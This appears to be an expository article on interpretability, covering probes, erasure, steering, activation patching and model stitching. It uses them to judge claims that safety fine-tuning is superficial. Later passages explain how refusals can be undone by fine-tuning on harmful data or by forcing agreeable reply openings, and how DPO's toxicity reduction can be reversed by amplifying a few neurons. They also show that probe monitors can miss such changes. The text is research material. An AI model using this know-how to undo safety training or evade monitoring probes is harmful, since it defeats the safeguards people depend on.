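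A linear probe can read many properties from days of the week arranged in a circle. The days form the corners of a heptagon, so a straight line can separate Monday, or Saturday and Sunday together, from the other days with an AUC of 1. But if the property is whether a day's position in the week is odd, the classes nearly alternate around the circle and the best linear AUC is only 0.67. Engels and colleagues call circular features linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but nonlinear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

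A probe that fits a smooth curve through the activations may describe points the model never uses. Engels and colleagues had suggested that points between two days on the circle formed by the days of the week might stand for times of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations up to halfway from one day to the next, and the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02. A shift of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the circle behaves more like seven separate states. They also cite work in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't compute with it.

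Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that is much harder to read in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. These networks process a sequence one step at a time and keep a single running activation. The smallest networks gave each symbol the same direction wherever it occurred and used magnitude to mark its position. For example, the sequence a, b, c might become a + 0.1b + 0.01c. The network reads b by first identifying a, the largest part, and removing it.

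In networks with 64 numbers per activation, swapping a symbol by replacing a linear subspace never worked. Adding the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled for the position, produced the intended sequence 87% of the time. Neither a linear probe nor an ordinary neural network could decode the whole sequence at once, but a probe designed for this code reached 98% accuracy. So even an ordinary neural network used as a probe can miss information that the network being studied uses.

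Networks with 512 or more numbers in their hidden state had a separate linear subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they note that large language models also have to fit many features into comparatively few coordinates.

### When the reader does the computing

The main objection to more expressive probes is that they may compute the property themselves. A probe given the grammatical number of the subject and verb can compute whether they agree, even if the model never has. In the extreme case, a probe as large as the model's remaining layers could compute from an early activation whatever those layers compute. Its accuracy would then reflect its own computation more than what the activations represent.

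One way to test a nonlinear probe is with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, for instance by giving each alarming word in the harmful requests a random label. If the probe predicts these labels as well as it predicts harmfulness, it may only be memorising words. Limiting the probe's capacity in advance makes memorising harder, which is another reason to use a rank-1 quadratic rather than a large network.

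If the same reader, with the same prompts and settings, succeeds on one checkpoint and fails on another, its own ability can't explain the difference. But every quadratic family contains the linear probes, so a quadratic reader will do well on the base model just by using the old linear code. Its score there doesn't show whether a nonlinear route already existed.

Erasure avoids this problem. The investigator applies LEACE to the activations of both checkpoints, then trains the same nonlinear reader on what remains. In the table, "high" means clearly above the reader's result on control labels.

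| Base, after erasure | Tuned, after erasure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Fine-tuning added a nonlinear code, or the ingredients for computing the property |
| High | High | The ingredients were there before fine-tuning |
| High | Low | Fine-tuning removed them or made them harder to read |
| Low | Low | This reader finds no nonlinear code in either checkpoint |

A quadratic probe can succeed on the tuned model where a refitted linear probe fails, even if fine-tuning did not recode the property. If the quadratic probe also succeeds on the base model after linear erasure, a simpler explanation is that fine-tuning removed the linear code and kept the nonlinear information that was already there.

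Failing to decode information is less conclusive than decoding it, because the information may still be present. Belrose and colleagues note that a network could in principle store information in encrypted form, which no practical probe could decode. An investigator who finds nothing can therefore report only which probes failed and on how many examples.

### A linear score without a linear representation

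Conversely, a good linear score doesn't prove that the model organises its activations around the property. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why. A wide enough network with random weights produces so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth property.

In one simulation, the inputs depended on two hidden numbers. A linear probe on an untrained network recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. Reverse predictivity measures how much of the variance in the activations the two numbers explain. At a width of 1,024, it was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.784 for a trained one and 0.994 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. The ordinary probe scored 1.000 on both trained networks. Two networks can therefore differ considerably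 in how prominent a property is, even when a refitted probe scores the same on both.

The team also tested image models, but not language models. A linear probe recovered object positions from DINOv3, a model pretrained on images without labels, with an R² of 0.88. Reverse predictivity was only 0.18, but this was well above the 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. A low value is not in itself a flaw, because a general-purpose model has many other things to represent.

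A comparison of checkpoints should also run every reader on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If a reader recovers the property there, it may be using only the words of the prompt.

### Does fine-tuning turn linear codes into nonlinear ones?

None of these studies directly tests whether fine-tuning replaces a linear code with a nonlinear one, and the question remains unsettled. Indirect evidence suggests that complete replacement is not the usual outcome. Duan's refitted linear probes typically recovered nearly all of the AUC lost in fine-tuning, so a change to a nonlinear code could account for little of that loss.

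Language models also seem to depend on linearly encoded information. Belrose and colleagues erased linear information about parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B, and its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. If the model had an equally usable nonlinear copy of the information, the erasure should have raised the loss less.

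Neither result is much evidence about whether a model has added nonlinear codes alongside the linear one, because a refitted linear probe can't detect them and erasure in a pretrained model doesn't show what later training might add. Training that penalises linear information may also behave differently from ordinary fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained this way would learn to encode the property in a completely nonlinear way.

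The losses that remained after refitting the linear probe, in OLMo 3 and in Dingeto's Pythia-160M, may partly reflect information recoded in a nonlinear form. Training a rank-1 quadratic probe and a small neural network on the same checkpoints, with control labels, would show whether either can recover any of that information.

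## How to test whether the model still uses what the probe reads

All the probes so far, linear or not, read activations. Fine-tuning can also change how the model uses its activations while leaving the activations themselves unchanged, and even a perfect probe would not detect that change.

### What happens above the probe

The activation at layer k depends only on the input tokens, their embeddings and the weights of layers 1 to k. If fine-tuning changes only the weights of later layers, every prompt produces exactly the same activation at layer k as before, and therefore the same probe score. Refitting or realigning the probe at that layer, or replacing it with a nonlinear one, cannot detect the change because the activations are identical. A probe on the tokens of a text also misses anything that changes only at the tokens after it, because the activation at each position does not depend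 on later positions.

This holds only if both checkpoints receive the same input. When a probe monitors text that the model writes, a change in the later layers alters the words, which then alter the activations at every layer. A monitor on live replies may therefore react to a change that the same probe misses on a fixed set of prompts.

In the running example, let s be a request's position along w, and suppose the base model refuses a request when s is above zero. If half the requests are harmful, the model handles 84% of all requests correctly. Suppose fine-tuning then flips the sign of the later weight that connects s to the refusal. The tuned model refuses most harmless requests and answers most harmful ones, so it is right 16% of the time. The probe's AUC is 0.921 for both models.

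Fine-tuning can also make smaller changes to how the model uses s. In the table, the model refuses when its decision score is positive. The variable t stands for prompt length, which is again unrelated to harm and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The probe's AUC is 0.921 in every row.

| What the later layers do with s | Decision score | Correct | d' of the decision score | Effect of moving +1 along w |
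|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow it | s | 84% | 2 | +1 |
| Follow it, with a higher threshold | s − 1.33 | 68% | 2 | +1 |
| Mix it with prompt length | s + t | 67% | 0.89 | +1 |
| Ignore it and never refuse | constant | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse it | −s | 16% | −2 | −1 |

The higher threshold and the mixing cost about the same accuracy, but only the mixing makes the model's ranking of the requests worse.

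Here, a model uses a property if changing that property inside the model changes what the model does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues in which a linear probe could decode the moral framing of a text from a pretrained model, although the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. The direction that encoded the framing was almost perpendicular to the direction the verdicts depended on.

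### Comparing the probe with the model's own answers

The easiest check needs no intervention. An investigator asks both checkpoints the probe's question on the same labelled prompts and records the log-odds of the two possible answers (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). The investigator can then compute an AUC and a d' from the log-odds, as with a probe's scores. Of the changes in the table, these two measures would reveal the mixing, the disuse and the reversal, and a shift in the average log-odds would reveal the higher threshold.

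The model's answers can stay the same while the mechanism changes. A tuned model might stop using s and rely instead on a feature for alarming words that is right equally often. The answers can also get worse because of some other feature, even though the model still uses s as before. To tell these cases apart, the investigator has to change the activations and see how the answers change.

### Removing the property

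If a model uses a property, taking the property out of its activations should change its output. The standard version of this test comes from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier for a property on BERT's activations and projected the activations onto its null space. Then they trained another classifier on what remained, and repeated this until no classifier did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest class. BERT's output layer then had to predict words from the stripped activations. (LEACE could now take the place of this procedure.)

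They needed two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage any removal of that size would do. The second gave the model the correct label back as an extra input and retrained the output layer, to check whether they had removed more than the property. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

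| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
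| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Elazar and colleagues removed properties from BERT's representations and found no correlation between how accurately a probe decoded a property and how much its removal harmed the model, although with six properties they could have detected only a strong correlation. A probe decoded phrase starts and coarse parts of speech about equally well, and far better than chance, but removing phrase starts did no harm while removing parts of speech did a great deal. They also count dependency labels as important, but the evidence is weaker because removing the labels took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, random removal did nearly as much damage, and giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 74%.

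Whether a property counts as used also depends on the task. These figures are for words that BERT could see in its input. For words hidden from BERT, as in its training, removing information about phrase ends reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Averages can also hide large differences between types of words. For hidden words, removing the coarse part of speech reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

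In the running example, removing w sets every request's s to zero. The base model then treats all requests alike and drops from 84% to 50%, while the reversed model rises from 16% to 50%. Both change by 34 points, so an investigator who reports only the size of the change would conclude that the two models depend on the feature equally and miss the reversal.

### Steering along the probe's direction

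An investigator can find the sign of s's effect on the decision by steering, which means adding a multiple of ŵ to the activations and measuring how the decision changes. A step of +1 makes the base model more likely to refuse and the reversed model less likely, and it has no effect on a model that does not use s.

If steering changes the output, the later layers are sensitive to the direction, but the direction may not matter on ordinary inputs. The steering step may be larger than any natural difference, or may move the activation to a place where the model behaves unusually. It makes sense to run a removal test as well, to check whether the output depends on the feature, because steering tests only whether the feature is enough to move the output.

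The last column of the table shows that the raw steering effect can also mislead. Mixing in prompt length makes s less important, but the response to a step of +1 stays the same. The standard deviation of the decision scores within each class has grown from 1 to 2.24, so the same step now equals only 0.45 standard deviations. Laubrock found large differences of this kind between real checkpoints. Within a class, the log-odds of the answers had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.53 in his base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained versions. Because a post-trained model can respond more strongly to almost anything, it is safer to also report steering effects in units of this spread.

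### Exchanging activations between checkpoints

Activation patching originally compared two inputs in one model. An investigator runs the model on one prompt, stores some activations, and inserts them while the model processes another prompt. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a version suited to comparing checkpoints, in which the input stays the same and the activations come from the other model. If inserting the tuned model's activations somewhere in the base model makes it behave like the tuned one, those activations are sufficient to produce the change in behavior. Prakash and colleagues had already compared a model with its fine-tuned versions in a 2024 study of how models keep track of objects. Laubrock cites that study for the conclusion that fine-tuning tends to strengthen existing mechanisms rather than create new ones.

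*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that measuring behaviour by the probability of an answer can miss components that lower performance. Using the log-odds between two answers is less likely to miss them.

Model stitching exchanges whole layers. The investigator takes the layers up to k from one checkpoint and the layers above k from the other, and passes the activations across the joint without any adjustment. This is possible because both checkpoints descend from the same pretrained weights. Joining the models at the probe's own layer answers the structural question directly. In the running example:

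| Lower layers | Upper layers | Correct if the later weight flipped | Correct if both halves changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 84% | 84% |
| Base | Tuned | 16% | 16% |
| Tuned | Base | 84% | 16% |
| Tuned | Tuned | 16% | 84% |

When only the later weight has flipped, the hybrids behave like whichever model supplied the upper layers. The change is above the probe, so no probe at or below the point where the two models are joined could have detected it.

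In the last column, the tuned model's lower layers write the feature with the opposite sign and its upper layers read it with the opposite sign, as in the transformed models of Lee and Kondor. The tuned model therefore uses the feature as the base model did. Both hybrids still fail, because each combines lower layers that write the feature with one sign and upper layers that read it with the other. A failed hybrid alone is not enough to show that the model's use of the feature has changed, so all four combinations are needed.

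Removal and steering tests also need to be run on the base model. If removing w lowers a tuned model's score by 20 points, the investigator can't tell what fine-tuning changed without knowing how much the same removal lowers the base model's score. Both tests should use the same intervention, prompts, layer and positions. If the feature has rotated, removing the old w from the tuned model would leave part of the feature in place, so it is worth repeating the test with a direction refitted to each checkpoint.

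### Probes and answers in six models

Laubrock's study is the most thorough comparison of this kind. He asked six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5) and their post-trained versions whether a German text came from a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Both versions of each model received the same plain prompt so that the prompt format would not affect the comparison.

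Probes at two thirds of the model's depth detected the information, with a median d' of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. However, the information was shallow, since classifiers that only counted words did as well or better.

The models made little use of what the probe reads when they answered. Many of their answers were close to chance, and several ranked the texts in the wrong order, giving a negative d', which a shifted threshold cannot produce. Post-training lowered d' by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), with a decrease in 14 of 18 comparisons. Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the summaries, and Qwen3 fell from −0.36 to −1.01 on the newspaper segments.

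This average is more reliable than the individual results. The mean fall was 0.29 when two other wordings of the prompt were included, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with every wording. The models also gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions, so the d' values describe small differences in preference between "human" and "AI" that rarely changed the answer.

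Laubrock tested probes from the base model on the post-trained version, and vice versa, re-standardising each time. On activations from the text itself, the average loss in d' was at most 0.15 at any depth. This stability is partly a ceiling effect, because most of the probes for the newspaper segments and summaries had already reached the largest d' their test sets could measure. On the chats, where a loss could be detected, the largest was 0.16.

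At the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the same kind of probe lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. Some of that loss came from a reorganisation that new probes could still read. But in four of the six families, new probes also did worse there on at least one set of texts after post-training, by up to 0.90. The same pair of models would therefore have seemed unchanged or greatly changed, depending on whether someone read only the text positions or only the final position.

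### Negated statements

Laubrock's German texts are confidential or under copyright, so nobody else can repeat that part of the study. He ran the same analyses on public data, 748 pairs of true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Post-training had the opposite effect on these data. The values are d', which has a maximum of 4.54 for this test set.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
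|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Apertus comes close to the running example in reverse. Its answers went from worse than chance to perfect, while refitted probes at the final position separated the statements perfectly both times. (The Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on the words "True" and "False", so their figures are less reliable.)

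Laubrock also trained a probe on plain statements, such as that Bokaro is in India, and tested it on negated ones from the same checkpoint. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, with a d' of −1.28 and −1.43, as if it detected only whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning it ranked them correctly, with a d' of 0.69 and 3.05. A probe trained on negated statements could not detect this change because it scored at its maximum both before and after fine-tuning, so the choice of training statements determines whether a probe can detect it.

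Post-training changed little for statements about miscellaneous facts, where most base models already answered nearly as well as the probes. In a third task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the effects were small and went in both directions, and Laubrock could not trace their cause.

### Where the change sits

For authorship, stitched models behaved like the model that supplied their lower layers, so post-training changed more than the last step before the answer. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d' of 0.43 and the version after supervised fine-tuning had −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the tuned one reached 0.59, while the reverse hybrid fell to −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline.

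The responsible weights were mostly in the early layers, below the depth at which one would usually place a probe. Probes on the text still missed the change because the early layers had changed what the model computes at the question and answer cue, which come after the text. Laubrock showed this by patching, exchanging the two checkpoints' activations at selected positions of the prompt at layer 16. Giving one checkpoint the other's activations for the text had almost no effect. Giving it the activations for the question and answer cue transferred the full difference, in both models and in both directions.

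It would be too simple to conclude that the text's own representation never changed. Laubrock repeated the patching at 12 depths and measured the share of the difference between the checkpoints that each exchange transferred:

share = (d' of patched recipient − d' of recipient) / (d' of donor − d' of recipient)

For authorship in OLMo 2, the text activations transferred nothing at any depth. In Apertus, they transferred between a fifth and two thirds of the difference at most depths up to layer 12, and nothing from layer 14 onwards.

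For negation, the statement mattered more. In OLMo 2, inserting the tuned model's activations for the statement at layer 12 raised the base model's d' from 0.34 to 2.59, 82% of the way to the tuned model's 3.09. The base model's upper layers could evidently use the new representation without retraining. The insertion also worked when the statement came before the question, so the statement's activations could not depend on the task. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement. In the other three models that Laubrock traced, inserting the statement's activations closed at most 19% to 45% of the gap, depending on the model. In all four models, the difference between the base and tuned versions had moved to the positions after the statement by about the middle of the network.

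These results show where the models differ, but not which computation causes the difference. A patch at the answer cue also inserts everything that this position has collected from the text in lower layers. Some hybrids also fell outside their parents' range. The Apertus hybrid's −0.50 is well below its parents' 0.43 and −0.04, and taking just the first layer from the tuned model raised the base model to 0.73. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on the miscellaneous facts, where all of them stayed within 0.08 of their parents' range. But the models were far above chance on those facts. Near chance, a small disturbance can reorder the texts, so the stitching itself may have caused some of the authorship effects.

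The experiments also don't establish that the models changed their use of the direction that a text probe reads. Testing this would require steering along that direction, or removing it, at the text positions in both checkpoints. Laubrock steered only at the final position, where the difference between the classes already contains the model's answer, and he treats the results as a consistency check. The safest conclusion is that the answers changed a good deal while the information in the text stayed about as easy to decode.

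### Changing the answers through the training data

Laubrock also tried to produce such a change deliberately. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of news articles. The labels on these judgments differed between runs. The table gives the d' of the models' answers about authorship.

| Added judgments | New articles of the same kind | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
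|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, formal texts labelled "AI" | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training with correct labels improved the model's answers on everything except the chats, where its answers became worse than chance. Probe performance barely changed. On the chats, a probe refitted at the final position had a d' of 1.42 in the base model and 1.32 after this training.

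A fixed probe helped test one explanation for the failure on the chats, which is that the features that mark AI writing in news articles point the wrong way in casual messages. Laubrock fitted a probe to news in the base model, and it ranked the chats with a d' of −0.44. If training on news taught the model to answer from those features, its answers to individual chats should follow the probe's scores. They did, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Classifiers based only on the wording of the news predicted the answers less well (0.32 and 0.43). This is good evidence that fine-tuning connected the answer to something the base model already represented.

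Activations at the answer position can change considerably without a matching change in the quality of the answers, so results from fixed probes there call for caution. In the run with random labels, probes moved between the base and tuned models lost 0.86 in d' in the upper layers on the newspaper segments, although the answers were no better or worse than in the run without added judgments. With correct labels, the loss was 2.09.

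It is unclear how far the experiment explains ordinary post-training. The run without added judgments did not reproduce the decline that OLMo 2 showed after its official fine-tuning, which used 47 times as many conversations and updated all the weights. Laubrock searched the official data by keyword and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true and none to judge authorship. This is consistent with the idea that post-training improves the judgments it contains examples of, but two tasks and a keyword search are too little evidence to establish it.

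### How interventions mislead

An intervention can move activations out of their normal range, where later layers may respond in ways they never do on real inputs. When Laubrock steered by two standard deviations, only 48% to 77% of the shifted texts stayed within the range of the real ones. He compared the effects with those of 100 control directions, half of them random directions from the part of the space where activations vary most and half differences between arbitrary groups of texts. The result depended on how he matched the step sizes. The direction that the model's own answers followed, which should have a large effect, beat the controls in 21 of 25 cases when all steps had the same length. It beat them in only 16 when each step was two standard deviations along its own direction, which keeps the controls closer to the normal range.

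Removal can damage features other than its target. Projecting out w also deletes the part of any other feature that lies along w. For example, if harmful prompts tend to be longer, some information about length will be lost. Removing random directions is a lenient control here too. Elazar and colleagues used a stricter one, giving the label back to the model after the removal.

A removal that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers and found that probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 percentage points lower, so those layers had largely restored the information. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks can also contain backup components that normally do nothing and become active when another component fails. This especially complicates comparisons between checkpoints. If fine-tuning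 adds a backup, removing w will do less harm than before, even though the model still uses w in the same way on ordinary inputs.

### Patching along a dormant direction

A subtler error occurs when an investigator patches along a single direction instead of replacing the whole activation. For a direction v of length 1, inserting the value from prompt A into the run on prompt B gives

h_new = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

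Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the output as if v carried a feature that the model uses, even when v does not. The effect requires two perpendicular directions. One is disconnected (its value differs between the prompts, but nothing downstream reads it), and the other is dormant (it could change the output, but its value is the same for both prompts).

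Suppose fine-tuning has disconnected w from the output in the running example, and the tuned model now refuses when its activation is high along a perpendicular direction m. Harmful and harmless requests have the same value along m. Let A be a harmful request at +1 along w and B a harmless one at −1. Patching B with A's value along w moves B by 2 along w and has no effect, which correctly shows that the model no longer uses w. Patching along v = (ŵ + m)/√2 instead moves B by √2 along v, which is +1 along w and +1 along m. The movement along m makes the model refuse, so the investigator would wrongly conclude that the model still recognises harm through v. The patch created that movement from a difference along w, and no natural pair of these requests differs along m.

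Replacing the whole activation exposes the error, because A and B have the same value along m and the replacement therefore has no effect. Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in a task where a model must choose between two names. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching their illusory direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. Checking that the patched activation has a normal size would not have revealed the error, since a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations.

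Not everyone accepts that this is an illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), as summarized in *Whose Effect Is It?*, argues that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the same mathematics could also mean the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the feature and normally cancel each other's effects, and that the patch disturbs only one of them. They consider it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. They don't reject patching, though. In the same task they found a direction that did carry the feature and confirmed it with further experiments on the mechanism. They also argued that patching is less prone to the illusion in the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer and that most probes read.

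The danger is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction whose patch changes the output most, because including a dormant component can make that change larger. The risk is lower for a probe's w, which is fitted to labels rather than chosen for its effect on the output. But if w loses its effect after fine-tuning, an investigator may search for a replacement that works, and any direction found that way should also pass the comparison with a patch of the whole activation.

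## How to judge claims that safety fine-tuning is superficial

Researchers who call safety fine-tuning superficial usually cite a probe that still works after fine-tuning, weights that have barely changed, or a small edit that restores the old behaviour. These findings support different conclusions because "superficial" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a fixed probe is relevant to only some of them.

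### Three meanings of "superficial"

Calling fine-tuning superficial can be a claim about knowledge. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model learns all its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mostly teaches it a style. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) takes this hypothesis as a starting point. If a fixed probe trained on the base model still recovers a property from the tuned model, fine-tuning has not removed that property, which supports part of the hypothesis. But the probe cannot show that fine-tuning added no knowledge, because additions can lie in its null space.

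Another meaning is that the model's representations changed little. A fixed probe provides direct evidence here, but only about one direction at one layer.

People also call safety training superficial when it is easy to undo. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, describes two results by Qi and colleagues. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on a small amount of harmful data changed its behaviour a great deal. In the models they attacked, safety also depended heavily on the first few tokens of the reply, so forcing a reply to begin agreeably could weaken refusals. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions against concluding from these results that all aligned models share one shallow structure. A fixed probe can't determine whether safety training is superficial in this sense, because reading activations doesn't measure how much effort it takes to undo the training.

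A change can be superficial in one sense but not another. A LoRA adapter may change representations throughout a model, yet anyone who has the adapter as a separate file can undo the change completely by leaving it out. A change can also be superficial in all three senses and still have severe consequences. In the running example, flipping the sign of one later weight makes the model answer most harmful requests, even though the flip adds no knowledge, leaves the activations at the probe's layer unchanged, and can be reversed with one edit.

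### From results to a diagnosis

The numbers in this table are illustrative and continue the running example, in which the probe's AUC on the base model is 0.92.

| Result on the tuned model | Diagnosis | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe 0.76, refitted probe 0.92 | Moved: a rotation of about 60° if the classes form round clouds | Does the refitted probe still work on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses? |
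| All linear readers 0.5, quadratic reader 0.92 | Recoded in a nonlinear form | Does the quadratic reader fail on control labels, and on the base model after linear erasure? |
| Fixed probe 0.92, but patching along w has a different effect than in the base model | Used differently | Were the inputs, layer, positions and step size the same in both models? |
| Fixed probe 0.92, but a direction in its null space now changes behaviour | New feature | Is the base model active along this direction on any other text? |
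| Every reader 0.5 | Lost, as far as these readers can tell | Do other layers, other positions or more training examples change the result? |

The fixed probe scores 0.92 in two rows of the table, and it would also score 0.92 on a model in which nothing relevant had changed. Only interventions can distinguish these cases.

Several changes can also occur together. A fixed AUC of 0.76 and a refitted AUC of 0.84 correspond to d' values of 1 and 1.41, which fits a 45° rotation combined with a loss of almost a third of the original separation. Changes can also cancel out in the fixed probe's AUC. If the direction rotates by 45° while the separation grows by a factor of 1.41, the fixed probe's AUC stays at 0.921 and only the refitted probe's AUC changes, rising to 0.977.

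Safety training could plausibly keep the harmfulness feature, add a refusal feature, and make the later layers depend on the new feature instead of the old one. The labels "used differently" and "new feature" would then both be correct, so reporting the result of each test is better than picking a single label.

### Toxicity after preference optimisation

The best-known mechanistic argument that safety fine-tuning is superficial comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a model less toxic. They fitted a linear probe for toxicity on the base version of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, using about 560,000 labelled online comments. The probe's input was the last layer's activations, averaged over all token positions, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

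The main text gives no score for this probe on the tuned model. The team used it for something else, which was to find the parts of the network that write toxic content. Each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward block (MLP) that adds this sum to the activation x:

Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

The key vector kᵢ determines which activations make neuron i respond, σ is a nonlinear function, and the value vector vᵢ is what the neuron then adds. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The ones they examined promoted insults and swear words.

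DPO lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet all the weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. Small changes in many layers added up to a shift in the activations, away from the region where the toxic neurons respond. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model bypasses its toxic capability instead of losing it. To test this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten in the tuned model. Its toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above the base model's, while its ability to predict ordinary text stayed the same.

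This is good evidence that the training was easy to undo, at least in one small model and for someone who can edit its weights. It is weaker evidence that representations changed little. A cosine of 0.99 still allows an angle of 8°, and such changes can accumulate over 24 layers. The activations also moved far enough to change the output. A fixed probe might have missed that movement, because a shift common to all inputs does not change the AUC.

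Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute part of this mechanism. They fitted the same kind of probe on four base models, with test accuracies above 91%, and selected the 256 neurons in each model that were most aligned with it. They then set these neurons in the base model to their average activations after DPO and left everything else alone. If DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons, this should reproduce most of its effect. The table gives the toxicity of the generated text. (The scores for GPT-2 differ from the earlier ones because the two teams used different toxicity detectors.)

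| Change to the base model | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons set to their values after DPO | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Probe direction subtracted at the last layer | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Four groups of neurons set to their values after DPO | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
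| Full DPO training | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, with the highest share in GPT-2. Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across all the MLP neurons. They took every neuron whose contribution along the probe direction had fallen and sorted them into four groups, by whether the value vector pointed with or against the probe and whether the activation had been positive or negative. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and achieved 85% and 94% of DPO's reduction in the other two.

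That match is less striking than it sounds, because the four groups together contain more than half of all MLP neurons and the team selected them for having moved in the desired direction. Neurons that had moved the other way stayed at their old values.

The analysis also has the blind spot of any single probe. It measures the change in neuron i's contribution as

Δᵢ = (mᵢ,base vᵢ,base − mᵢ,DPO vᵢ,DPO)·ŵ

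so the part of the change perpendicular to ŵ drops out. Patching makes up for this to some extent, because it changes a neuron's whole output. For the same reason, it can't show that the movement along ŵ did the work. Subtracting the probe direction alone achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction, so the direction matters, but other directions may matter too. When Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with three toxicity directions in GPT-2, many value vectors turned out to be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

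Amplifying seven neurons can undo the effect of DPO even though the toxic neurons contribute little to that effect, because an intervention can restore toxic output without reversing what training changed. Multiplying a key vector by ten can produce toxic text through a mechanism that DPO barely changed, much as steering can alter an output that normally depends on something else. The ease of an attack is therefore evidence about robustness, but only weak evidence about how the training worked.

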